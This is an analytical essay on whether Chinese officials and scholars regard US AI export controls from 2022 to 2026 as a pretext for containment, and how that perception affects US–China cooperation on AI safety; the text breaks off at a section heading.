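# Perceived pretext in AI restrictions and rivals' willingness to cooperate on safety

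## What is restricted, what cooperation is at stake and what a pretext is

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI. In 2026 it barred foreigners from two American AI models for eighteen days, and later that year it began requiring licences for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. US officials justify these measures mainly on national security grounds, but they also justify some of the measures by the dangers of AI itself, such as the help it could give to people who want to build biological weapons. Chinese officials and many Chinese scholars call these reasons a pretext for containment, their term for a US policy of holding back China's development as a whole.

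The dispute matters for AI safety because some dangers from AI cross borders, and a government that wants a rival's help against them needs the rival to believe its safety proposals are sincere. If Chinese officials think Washington talks about safety when it wants to keep a lead, they may treat even a sincere proposal as insincere. It is an open question how often this happens, how much it hinders cooperation, and whether that is a reason to keep safety restrictions separate from competitive ones. Safety restrictions aim to lower the chance of serious harm from AI, whoever develops it, while competitive restrictions aim to keep or widen a lead over a rival.

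### The restrictions

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain users abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues most of the controls that affect AI. It can attach a licence requirement to a product, a destination, a use, or a particular company, which it puts on its Entity List. It can also announce how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter may apply but should expect a refusal.

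| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Chip controls | Licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| 17 October 2023 | First extension | New chip thresholds; licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China |
| 2 December 2024 | Second extension | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List |
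| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed AI models |
| 13 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | End of enforcement, two days before companies had to comply |
| 12 June 2026 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, lifted on 30 June |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips in data centres, wherever they are, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

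The 2022 controls covered finished chips and the means of making them. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), licence applications for equipment going to Chinese-owned factories that make more advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below) would face a presumption of denial, and US persons would need a licence to support such plants. Officials cited weapons development, faster military decisions, surveillance and human rights abuses as reasons for the controls. A year later, BIS added a threshold for performance density, to catch chips that makers might design to fall just under the old limit, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The requirement for subsidiaries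 is still law, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported that BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026, after the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure.

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced a package that moved further up the supply chain, to software tools, equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Diffusion Rule covered the whole world and created a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the rule's quotas of computing power for individual countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)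 that it would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status.

Some of the controls have also loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

The June 2026 order differed in that it was a letter to a single company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United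 States, including those on Anthropic's staff, and to comply the company switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Fortune (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which leaves unclear whether the government was worried about the model's dangers or about US advantage.

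Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on AI chips. The Diffusion Rule had included such a control, but BIS never enforced it.

The November 2026 BIS rule addressed a gap in the chip controls, which had let Chinese companies that could not import a chip rent time on one in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence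 requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there pass them on. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent circumvention of the existing restrictions, and attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The cooperation at stake

The US and China could cooperate on some AI risks without sharing chips or training data. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong looked for areas where the risk crosses borders, neither country can deal with it alone, and neither has to open its most sensitive technology. Cai's suggestions include notifying each other of model accidents, committing to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, banning AI attacks on hospitals and power grids,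 and agreeing on how to test whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build.

Distrust could harm four kinds of cooperation, which require different amounts of trust. An incident warning requires little: one government tells the other that a model has failed dangerously, or that an attack under way did not come from its side. But the sender admits a weakness, and will hesitate if it expects the other to use the admission to justify a new restriction. Agreed limits are promises not to build or do certain things. Each party must believe that the limit binds both and that the other did not choose the threshold to preserve its own lead.

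Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it may require access to data centres, chip records or model tests, which is close to what Cai expects both sides to withhold. A government that suspects its rival's motives will see an inspector as a spy. Scientific exchange (joint papers, visits, shared test methods) depends less on governments' promises and more on thousands of decisions by universities, funders, visa officers and researchers. Suspicion could therefore ruin one kind of cooperation and barely affect another.

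### Pretext, mixed motives and perceived pretext

A pretext is a stated reason for a measure that does not explain why the measure was chosen. A reason can be a pretext even if the danger it cites is real. An official may be right that AI could help amateurs make a biological weapon, and sincerely fear it, but still be offering a pretext if the wish for an industrial lead was the deciding reason for choosing a chip ban over, say, compulsory testing of models.

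One can apply the definition by removing each reason in turn and asking whether the restriction would still have been imposed. Suppose a government restricts chip sales and cites safety, but also has a competitive interest. The safety reason is a pretext if the government would have imposed the same restriction without the safety worry, but not without the competitive interest. If the reverse holds, the stated reason is honest and the competitive gain is a by-product. In all other cases, the motives are mixed. Neither reason may have been enough alone, or each may have been. Proof that Washington would have restricted the chips without the safety worry is therefore not enough to show a pretext, since the worry might also have been enough on its own.

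Official US statements often mix security and safety aims with competitive ones. In the 2024 release, BIS named two primary objectives, to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its domestic chip industry. The second looks competitive, though BIS presented that industry as a threat to US and allied security. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that AI could let non-experts design chemical or biological weapons, which is a safety concern on any definition. It also cited the export control statute, in which Congress tied national security to US leadership in science and technology. Four months later, announcing the rule's withdrawal, BIS wrote that its new steps would "maintain global AI dominance". The US government's *AI Action Plan* likewise describes a race for global dominance. These aims are hardly hidden, since the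 government announced them, but rivals can easily quote such statements back the next time it gives safety as its reason.

Some people also want a lead for the sake of safety. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for compulsory testing of the largest models and tighter chip controls by a coalition of democracies. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University were suspicious of the essay, but their paper *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) concluded that safety claims and commercial interests can reinforce each other. That describes mixed motives, which is a milder charge than pretext. A chip control adopted for Amodei's reasons is still a competitive measure in the sense used here, because it works by widening a lead and does nothing to prevent accidents in the leader's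 own laboratories. A law that combined it with compulsory testing would be bundling, which means justifying or administering a competitive measure as a safety measure, or putting both in one instrument.

A perceived pretext is a rival's belief that a stated reason is a pretext, whether or not the belief is true. Rivals can wrongly suspect an honest government, or go years without suspecting a dishonest one. Outsiders may have little evidence of a government's motive, as with the June 2026 order. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards together with the US government before the launch, but still had to infer the government's concern from verbal evidence and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Officials in Beijing had even less evidence. Their willingness to cooperate would depend on what they concluded about the motive, whether or not they were right.

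### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation is difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for protection from harm caused by accidents, misuse or loss of control, and "security" for protection against an adversary. Some compounds are clear, such as *guojia anquan* (national security), but *rengong zhineng anquan* ("AI *anquan*") can mean AI safety, the security of AI systems against attack, or both.

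The complaint that Washington uses *anquan* ("safety" or "security") as a pretext can mean either that the military case for the chip controls hides an economic aim or that American worry about catastrophic AI risk is itself a cover. Evidence that the Chinese army uses restricted chips would help to answer the first complaint but would be irrelevant to the second. US officials have defended most of the restrictions on grounds of national security, so a Chinese official who dismisses the *anquan* argument for them may not be thinking of AI safety at all. Where an English version of the remark has "safety", the word may be the translator's choice.

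The ambiguity can also affect how Chinese readers receive an American proposal for talks on AI safety. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", which Washington gave as a reason for its chip controls. Distrust of that reason can spread to the proposal without any argument linking the two.

### Three options

Debates about all this tend to run together three things that the United States could do:

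1. drop the controls;
2. keep them and call them competitive;
3. keep them and call them safety measures.

Separation means justifying and administering safety measures separately from competitive measures. Both can stay in place, so the case for separation depends on comparing the second option with the third. The same chips stay out of China under both options, but the explanation differs, and the office in charge and the legal instrument may differ too.

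A little arithmetic helps here. Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ stand for the amount of safety cooperation that China would offer under each option. Then the whole loss from controls that carry a safety label is

*K*₁ − *K*₃ = (*K*₁ − *K*₂) + (*K*₂ − *K*₃).

The first bracket is the cooperation lost to the restriction itself, and the second is the cooperation lost to its label. Only the second is a reason for separation. If the total loss were ten units and nine came from the restriction, honest labelling would recover one. The second bracket could be zero if Beijing minds losing the chips and ignores the explanation, or negative if open talk of dominance offends it more than talk of safety.

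Many public arguments compare the first option with the other two. Graylin and Rosenwasser, for example, argue that the chip controls failed, since the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. They add that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on the model-routing platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They also report that the Chinese company Z.ai released a model it advertised as free of borders on the day after the June order. This evidence is open to dispute, because the usage figures measure the popularity of cheap, open models, and nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips. Cai also thinks that pressure may backfire on Washington, but says that it could, rather than must, stimulate Chinese capability.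 If the controls do fail, they would do so whichever of the two names they were given.

Defenders who answer that the controls slow China's military AI are arguing over the same comparison from the other side. The trade researcher who objected to "long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025) was, in effect, arguing over it too, since a new label would not change the reach of American law.

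Restrictions with mixed motives fit neither the second option nor the third very well. The Diffusion Rule had a passage on chemical and biological weapons and another on technological leadership, so neither "purely competitive" nor "a safety measure" would have fully described it. Separating the two motives in such a rule would mean splitting it into two rules or, at the least, stating both reasons and identifying which provisions serve each.

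## Finding out how Chinese officials and scholars read the restrictions

People in China have to infer the motives behind a restriction from outside, and those who publish their conclusions differ in authority. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry speak for the government. The Commerce Ministry also runs China's own export controls, so it is the ministry that would carry out any retaliation it threatens. State newspapers such as Global Times and China Daily keep to the government's line and choose which scholars to quote, but their editorials don't commit any ministry to anything. Professors speak only for themselves, but they are worth reading because they explain their reasoning and sometimes criticise Beijing as well as Washington. Engineers and company heads don't speak officially for China in diplomacy, though their laboratories would have to carry out much of any safety agreement.

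### The ministries' wording from 2022 to 2026

Chinese officials had voiced most of their complaint within a week of the first chip controls. On 8 October 2022, the day after BIS announced the controls, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them an abuse of trade measures, meant to preserve American "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022). Techlife News' *China Lashes Out at Latest U.S. Export Controls on Chips* (2022) quotes Mao at greater length, saying that the US acted "out of the need to maintain its sci-tech hegemony". Mao was accusing Washington of pretext in the strict sense, because she named a different motive from the military and human rights concerns it had given.

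Six days later, Mao used the phrase that lasted, opposing Washington's "overstretching of the national security concept and abuse of export control measures", according to the official transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022). Mao added that curbs placed "for political purposes" would hurt others and backfire on the US.

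Other Chinese bodies spoke more about business at first. Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022) reported the Commerce Ministry's complaint that the measures harmed American exporters as well as Chinese companies. The China Semiconductor Industry Association said that it was "troubled" by the use of national security in trade policy. In the English version reproduced in ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, it warned that the controls would damage trust, goodwill and the spirit of cooperation. It meant trust between companies in the chip trade, which matters less for a safety agreement than trust between governments.

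The ministries have since repeated Mao's phrase and added new accusations as the American rules have expanded. When BIS extended the controls in October 2023, the Commerce Ministry added "unilateral bullying", as China Daily (2023) reported. After the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, the ministry accused it of economic coercion and of "saying one thing and doing another", according to iChongqing's *China Firmly Opposes U.S. Semiconductor Export Control Measures* (2024).

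The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied worldwide, and China's Commerce Ministry broadened its complaint accordingly. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that the ministry objected to the rule's reach beyond American territory and to the obstacles it created for third parties trading with China. A day later, a journalist asked about the rule at the Foreign Ministry, where spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to the Commerce Ministry's answer and then went further. He accused the US of "politicizing and weaponizing trade and tech issues" to suppress China, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). By October 2025 the Commerce Ministry was also using the term "long-arm jurisdiction", in its English text on new additions to the Entity List.

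Most of these additions closely follow what the US had just done, so they are poor evidence that Beijing's view of American motives became more negative over the four years. Mao had already given the most negative reading in the first week. The standard phrase also doesn't show which restrictions Beijing finds least sincere, because the ministries use it for almost all of them. In April 2026 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) applied it to export control bills that had only passed a committee of the House of Representatives.

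In September 2025, after the US put Chinese companies in semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace, trade and logistics on the Entity List, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused Washington of bullying "under the pretext of safeguarding international order and national security". One sentence earlier, it had accused the US of "overstretching" national security. These are different charges, since officials may overstretch the concept out of sincere but excessive fear.

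In July 2026 the dispute moved from chips to models. American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese companies for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the possible sanctions "AI hegemony" and a double standard, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). To support the charge of a double standard, the ministry claimed that many American AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

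A double standard can be evidence of a pretext. If distillation itself worried Washington, it should also worry about American companies that do it. But this evidence is weak, because a government may sincerely fear a rival state's companies more than its own. The ministry went further in September, after the FBI and two other agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry said the US was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", and that the Foreign Ministry answered an essay by Amodei with a warning against fearmongering.

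Both ministries condemned the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026, the day after the US announced it. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo used many of the previous four years' terms in two sentences, including overstretching, abuse, economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry accused the US of departing from a consensus between the two heads of state and said China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted. The threat went further than Mao's response in October 2022, which only predicted that the curbs would backfire. The complaint about the broken consensus is separate from the question of pretext, because a government could be frank about its reasons and still break its promises.

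### National security, AI safety and "pan-securitization"

The Chinese text of the November statement shows which meaning of *anquan* ("safety" or "security") the Commerce Ministry intended. In *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), as published by the business news site 每经网, the ministry objects that the US has extended the concept of national security too widely (*fanhua guojia anquan gainian*, 泛化国家安全概念). English versions of official statements usually translate *fanhua* as "overstretched", although Global Times used "generalized". Since *guojia anquan* can only mean national security, the ministry was attacking the national security case for the chip controls, and did not comment on whether American fears of dangerous AI are sincere. The same is true of the September 2025 text containing the word "pretext", which concerned national security and international order.

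Chinese writers also use a related noun, *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), usually translated as "pan-securitization". In the study of international relations, officials "securitize" an issue when they come to treat it as a security threat and so justify exceptional measures. The prefix *fan* ("pan-") makes the term a complaint that they do this to nearly everything. The idea resembles the ministries' "overstretching", and neither requires bad faith, since officials who securitize a technology may sincerely believe it is a threat.

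Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has applied the idea to AI. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao describes how American policy documents first treated AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. Xiao calls this a structural turn that still shapes policy, and does not present it as a trick. In a later article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao warns that "excessive securitisation of technology can deepen mistrust". If Xiao is right, American officials could lose Chinese trust by treating too many things as threats, even if they never misstate their reasons.

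### What Chinese officials propose instead

Beijing's complaint has been so steady partly because China has its own programme for AI governance. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after BIS extended the chip controls. In it, China claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. By that standard, a chip control is wrong even if the government imposing it is honest about its reasons.

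Chinese officials have kept to this position. When the state broadcaster CCTV asked about a race between China and the US, Mao replied that AI "should not be owned by major countries", and cited the Initiative (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). At the United Nations in Geneva a month later, the ambassador Jia Guide told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI, and spoke of bridging "AI divides". Chen (2026) reports the speech in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Many of the governments at such a meeting own few advanced chips, so the talk of divides may also win China allies against the controls.

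Chinese officials who object to the restrictions are not denying that AI is dangerous. In June 2026, the disarmament ambassador Shen Jian told a UN meeting on military AI that responsible military use mattered for the common security of humanity (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026). In July, Xi gave one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety and urged countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Officials who thought AI safety was an American invention would have little reason to ask other countries to take it up. Their stated objection is to the idea that the danger justifies excluding China from the technology.

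This bears on how much harm comes from a restriction and how much from its label. "Bullying", "economic coercion", "long-arm jurisdiction" and "hegemony" are complaints about the restriction, and Beijing could make them all about a control that Washington openly called competitive. "Pretext", "overstretching" and "saying one thing and doing another" are complaints about the reasons given or about candour, which honest labelling might partly answer. Judging by the words alone, a new label would leave much of the official complaint unanswered. The number of phrases of each kind does not measure how much either grievance affects Chinese decisions.

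### Scholars on American motives

Chinese scholars do not all agree with one another or with the ministries, and their disagreements show that more than one view can appear in public. Many of those who have published on the AI restrictions study the US or international security at Fudan University in Shanghai or Tsinghua University in Beijing, so agreement among them would be weak evidence of what Chinese academics in general think.

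The simplest view is that the controls are meant to contain China and that security is a pretext. In the China Daily report *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*, Ma (2022) writes that officials and experts believed the first controls were a "well-calculated and systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". State newspapers often make this argument, but the scholars they quote can be making a different one.

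The newspaper Global Times argues in *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) that Washington calls China a threat whenever China is about to take the lead in some field. To support this, it quotes Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, who says that rather than hyping a threat, the US "is in a state of panic over China's AI development". Because a government in a panic believes in the threat, Lü's remark fits sincere error better than pretext, though the panic could be about losing the lead rather than military danger.

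Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, told Chen in September 2026 that Americans worry that China will catch up if they slow down or regulate, so they focus more on containing China and less on safety. That differs from accusing Americans of using safety as a pretext. But Xin added that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". American negotiators could propose limits that bind both countries equally in response to this warning about what safety rules could become.

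The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could easily have looked like a pretext, since the letter to Anthropic gave no details. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily opinion article by Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2026), compares the order to Cold War tactics, but it also makes a practical objection. Anthropic could not check the nationality, identity and purposes of its users, so it took the models offline everywhere, and Wang and Zhang conclude that using old export control methods on AI is "both naive and futile". This objection does not show that the order was a pretext, because a government can sincerely adopt a measure that turns out to be futile. If anything, the order is an awkward example of containing China, because it deprived Americans of two leading American models and somewhat reduced the US lead while they were offline.

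Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who suggested areas for cooperation in the Guancha.cn interview, comes closest to describing the restrictions as a real security policy that has spread too far. Cai divides their growth into three stages. The first Trump administration restricted particular companies and transactions they judged risky, most famously by putting Huawei on the Entity List. The Biden administration looked for what limits a country's AI capability, and so extended the restrictions to the whole chain from chip design and manufacturing to memory and model training. The second Trump administration is also competing for customers in the rest of the world by exporting American chips, models and standards as a package.

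Biden officials called their approach a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies directly relevant to national security. Cai objects that the yard kept growing as officials added equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory. A pretext could explain this growth, but so could a sincere effort to close loopholes. Officials who sincerely want to keep a military rival from training powerful models will also want to restrict chipmaking machines if the rival responds to a ban on finished chips by making its own. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to find restricted items that help American companies but add nothing to the stated security aim, and Cai names none in the interview.

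Cai also sees different motives within the American government. In Cai's account, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies worry about unlikely but very serious dangers, and are ready to restrict a technology in advance even if it has great commercial value. The Commerce Department has to weigh national security against industrial competitiveness. Since Commerce issues the export controls, they would tend to reflect mixed motives even if all its officials were sincere. Cai does see security language hiding other interests in a domestic dispute over a data centre in Utah. Somebody linked local opponents to China, and the allegation later proved to have no evidence behind it.

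Another suspicion is that Washington treats access to chips as something to sell. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a draft BIS rule that the press reported in March 2026. The draft set three levels of scrutiny for buyers around the world:

- Fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for an exemption, with conditions.
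- Larger purchases would probably have needed approval from the US government before the buyer could seek a licence.
- For more than 200,000 chips going to one entity, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

The Fudan centre compares the draft with an earlier arrangement in which the United Arab Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. It thinks the US is moving towards a system in which other countries' data centres depend on a political bargain with the White House.

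The investment condition looks suspicious by the test of removing each reason in turn, because money spent in the US does not make a foreign data centre safer. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, raised a similar concern that the Trump administration meant to use the controls as leverage over allies. But the draft required the security assurances as well as the investment, the government withdrew it by 13 March, and a White House official told Axios that it did not reflect Trump's position. The draft is better evidence of what some officials were considering than of why the US imposed the existing controls on China.

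The centre's reading of the H200 decision shows how hard this kind of suspicion is to dispel. BIS had loosened a control, but the centre suggested that limits on volume and performance could keep foreign chipmakers "in a long-term follower position" more cheaply than a complete ban. That may be correct. But a concession will not change the minds of readers who attribute both tighter and looser controls to a wish for advantage, so American officials should not expect a partial opening to gain much trust among them.

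Yao Xu and Guo Borui, also of Fudan, are suspicious of a company, Anthropic. In an article for the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, they ask who would gain from the policies in Amodei's June essay. They note that Anthropic already pays for extensive testing of its models, so a law that required testing would cost it little, while smaller companies, universities and open-source developers would face heavy new costs. They also note that Amodei asked for a ban on the *domestic* use of fully autonomous weapons, and argue that a framework concerned with the safety of humanity would apply the ban everywhere.

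The argument about autonomous weapons is stronger than the one about testing costs because it compares the stated reason with the reach of the proposal. A company that believed in testing would also have started early and wanted a law. A second article from the centre, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), questions the timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown in frontier AI research, which came a few days after the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation close to a trillion dollars.

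Unlike the ministries' complaints about chip controls, these two articles question AI safety claims in the narrow sense. They criticise a private company, but Chinese officials may not distinguish between companies and the government. Li Meng (李萌) reports in *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用* that when Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China opposed politicising and weaponising technology and trade. Guo had used much the same words about the US government eight months earlier.

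### Scholars on distrust and cooperation

Xiao's September article focuses more on whether each government acts consistently than on whether the US is sincere. Xiao writes that the US says it wants to discuss the shared risks of advanced AI, but increasingly treats China's development of advanced AI as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and controls. China calls for technical talks free of politics but has published no clear agenda, which leaves the US to propose many of the topics. Xiao asks both governments to act in line with their stated aims.

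The article also describes both governments citing security concerns about each other's products. The Trump administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then forbade its staff to use the model. Each side could call the other's reason a pretext. This should make Chinese accusers more cautious, since they presumably believe at least some of their own government's security concerns are real.

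Xiao suggests that governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and should stop describing every development in AI as part of a strategic rivalry. A government could follow the first suggestion without changing or relabelling any existing control. The second would be harder to follow for an American administration that has openly made AI dominance its goal. It is also in tension with honest labelling, which might require officials to talk about rivalry more often.

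Xiao's March essay describes a more serious obstacle. Xiao writes that Western security thinking holds that governments can build trust step by step through rules and transparency, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". Xiao also reports a widespread view in China that the American-led AI framework is exclusive and that the talk of security hides a plan to contain China.

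These two beliefs together would make early distrust especially damaging. Suppose the US proposes a modest agreement, with inspections to check that both sides are keeping it. American officials might expect the inspections to build the trust needed for a larger agreement. Chinese officials who want trust first would see accepting the same proposal as a risk they did not yet have reason to take. The chip controls would then have undermined trust before negotiations over inspections began, and better-designed inspections would not repair it.

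There are reasons to doubt that the obstacle is this firm. In the essay, Xiao generalises about two diplomatic cultures without giving any cases to support the contrast. Governments of any culture also tend to demand trust first when they dislike what is on offer. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to open an official dialogue on AI while most of the controls were still in force. Distrust had therefore not prevented talks, though agreeing to talk is much easier than letting in inspectors.

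Xiao also argues in the essay that the obstacle need not be final, because AI is changing the logic. A system that gets out of control can harm countries on both sides of a rivalry, so Xiao proposes narrow cooperation that needs little trust, such as exchanging information about accidents and keeping communication channels open in a crisis, to reduce the chance of a miscalculation. Xiao's articles also mention continuing unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, many of whom have similar concerns about where AI is going.

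### Engineers and company heads

People in Chinese AI companies may have stronger feelings about American AI companies than the professors do. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post spread widely in September 2026, and most of the comments that Zhang found on Chinese technology forums supported it.

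Zhang concludes that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to think those researchers are motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. A popular post and its comments cannot show how common that belief is, since people who disagree may well stay silent. Liu also wrote as an individual, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked for its removal. Censorship constrains all public writing in China, and Liu broke off a remark about communism in the post for fear that the rest would not pass the censors.

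Another of Zhang's observations helps to explain the Fudan articles on Anthropic. At a machine learning conference in Seoul in the summer of 2026, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Amodei supports export controls because he believes democracies should lead in a very powerful technology. The attendee, who had worked around AI for years, found this almost too simple to be true. Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing tend to miss sincere conviction because they look for motives in company accounts and opinion polls. Yao and Guo's attention to Anthropic's share sale fits that description. One conversation is thin evidence, but if Zhang is right, better explanations from American officials may not help much, because their Chinese readers will be looking for the self-interest behind them.

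The heads of Chinese laboratories have been more restrained. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) and emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Unlike Liu, they can direct how their companies test and release models. But Xiao also points out that much of the expertise on advanced AI is in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis.

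## Judging whether the accusation is believed or used for bargaining

Chinese officials who call the restrictions a pretext may believe it. They may also say it because it puts Washington on the defensive and may win over other governments. Both can be true, because people often bargain with complaints they believe.

How much the accusation harms cooperation depends on whether officials believe it, use it for bargaining, or both. Officials who believe it may turn down safety proposals that would benefit China because they expect a hidden purpose, and a concession on chips will not by itself change their minds. Officials who only bargain with it will agree once they are offered enough in return. Calling the chip controls competitive would not make them more willing to agree, because they never believed the accusation. Officials who do both might accept a concession and still insist on unusual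 safeguards.

Outsiders can't observe the belief, but they can ask four questions about the speaker's conduct:

1. **Private speech:** does the speaker say the same in private as in public?
2. **Price:** does the speaker give up anything of value by acting on the belief?
3. **Timing:** did the behaviour that the belief is supposed to explain begin before its supposed cause?
4. **Consistency:** does the speaker apply the same standard to itself?

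An answer is informative only if believers and non-believers would tend to behave differently. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | belief) ÷ P(evidence | no belief)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is equally likely to believe or disbelieve its own accusation. If 95 per cent of believers and 90 per cent of non-believers would complain at a press conference, hearing the complaint raises the probability of belief from 50 to only 51 per cent. If 30 per cent of believers but only 10 per cent of non-believers would refuse a valuable agreement, a refusal raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent.

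### Private speech: the Geneva talks of May 2024

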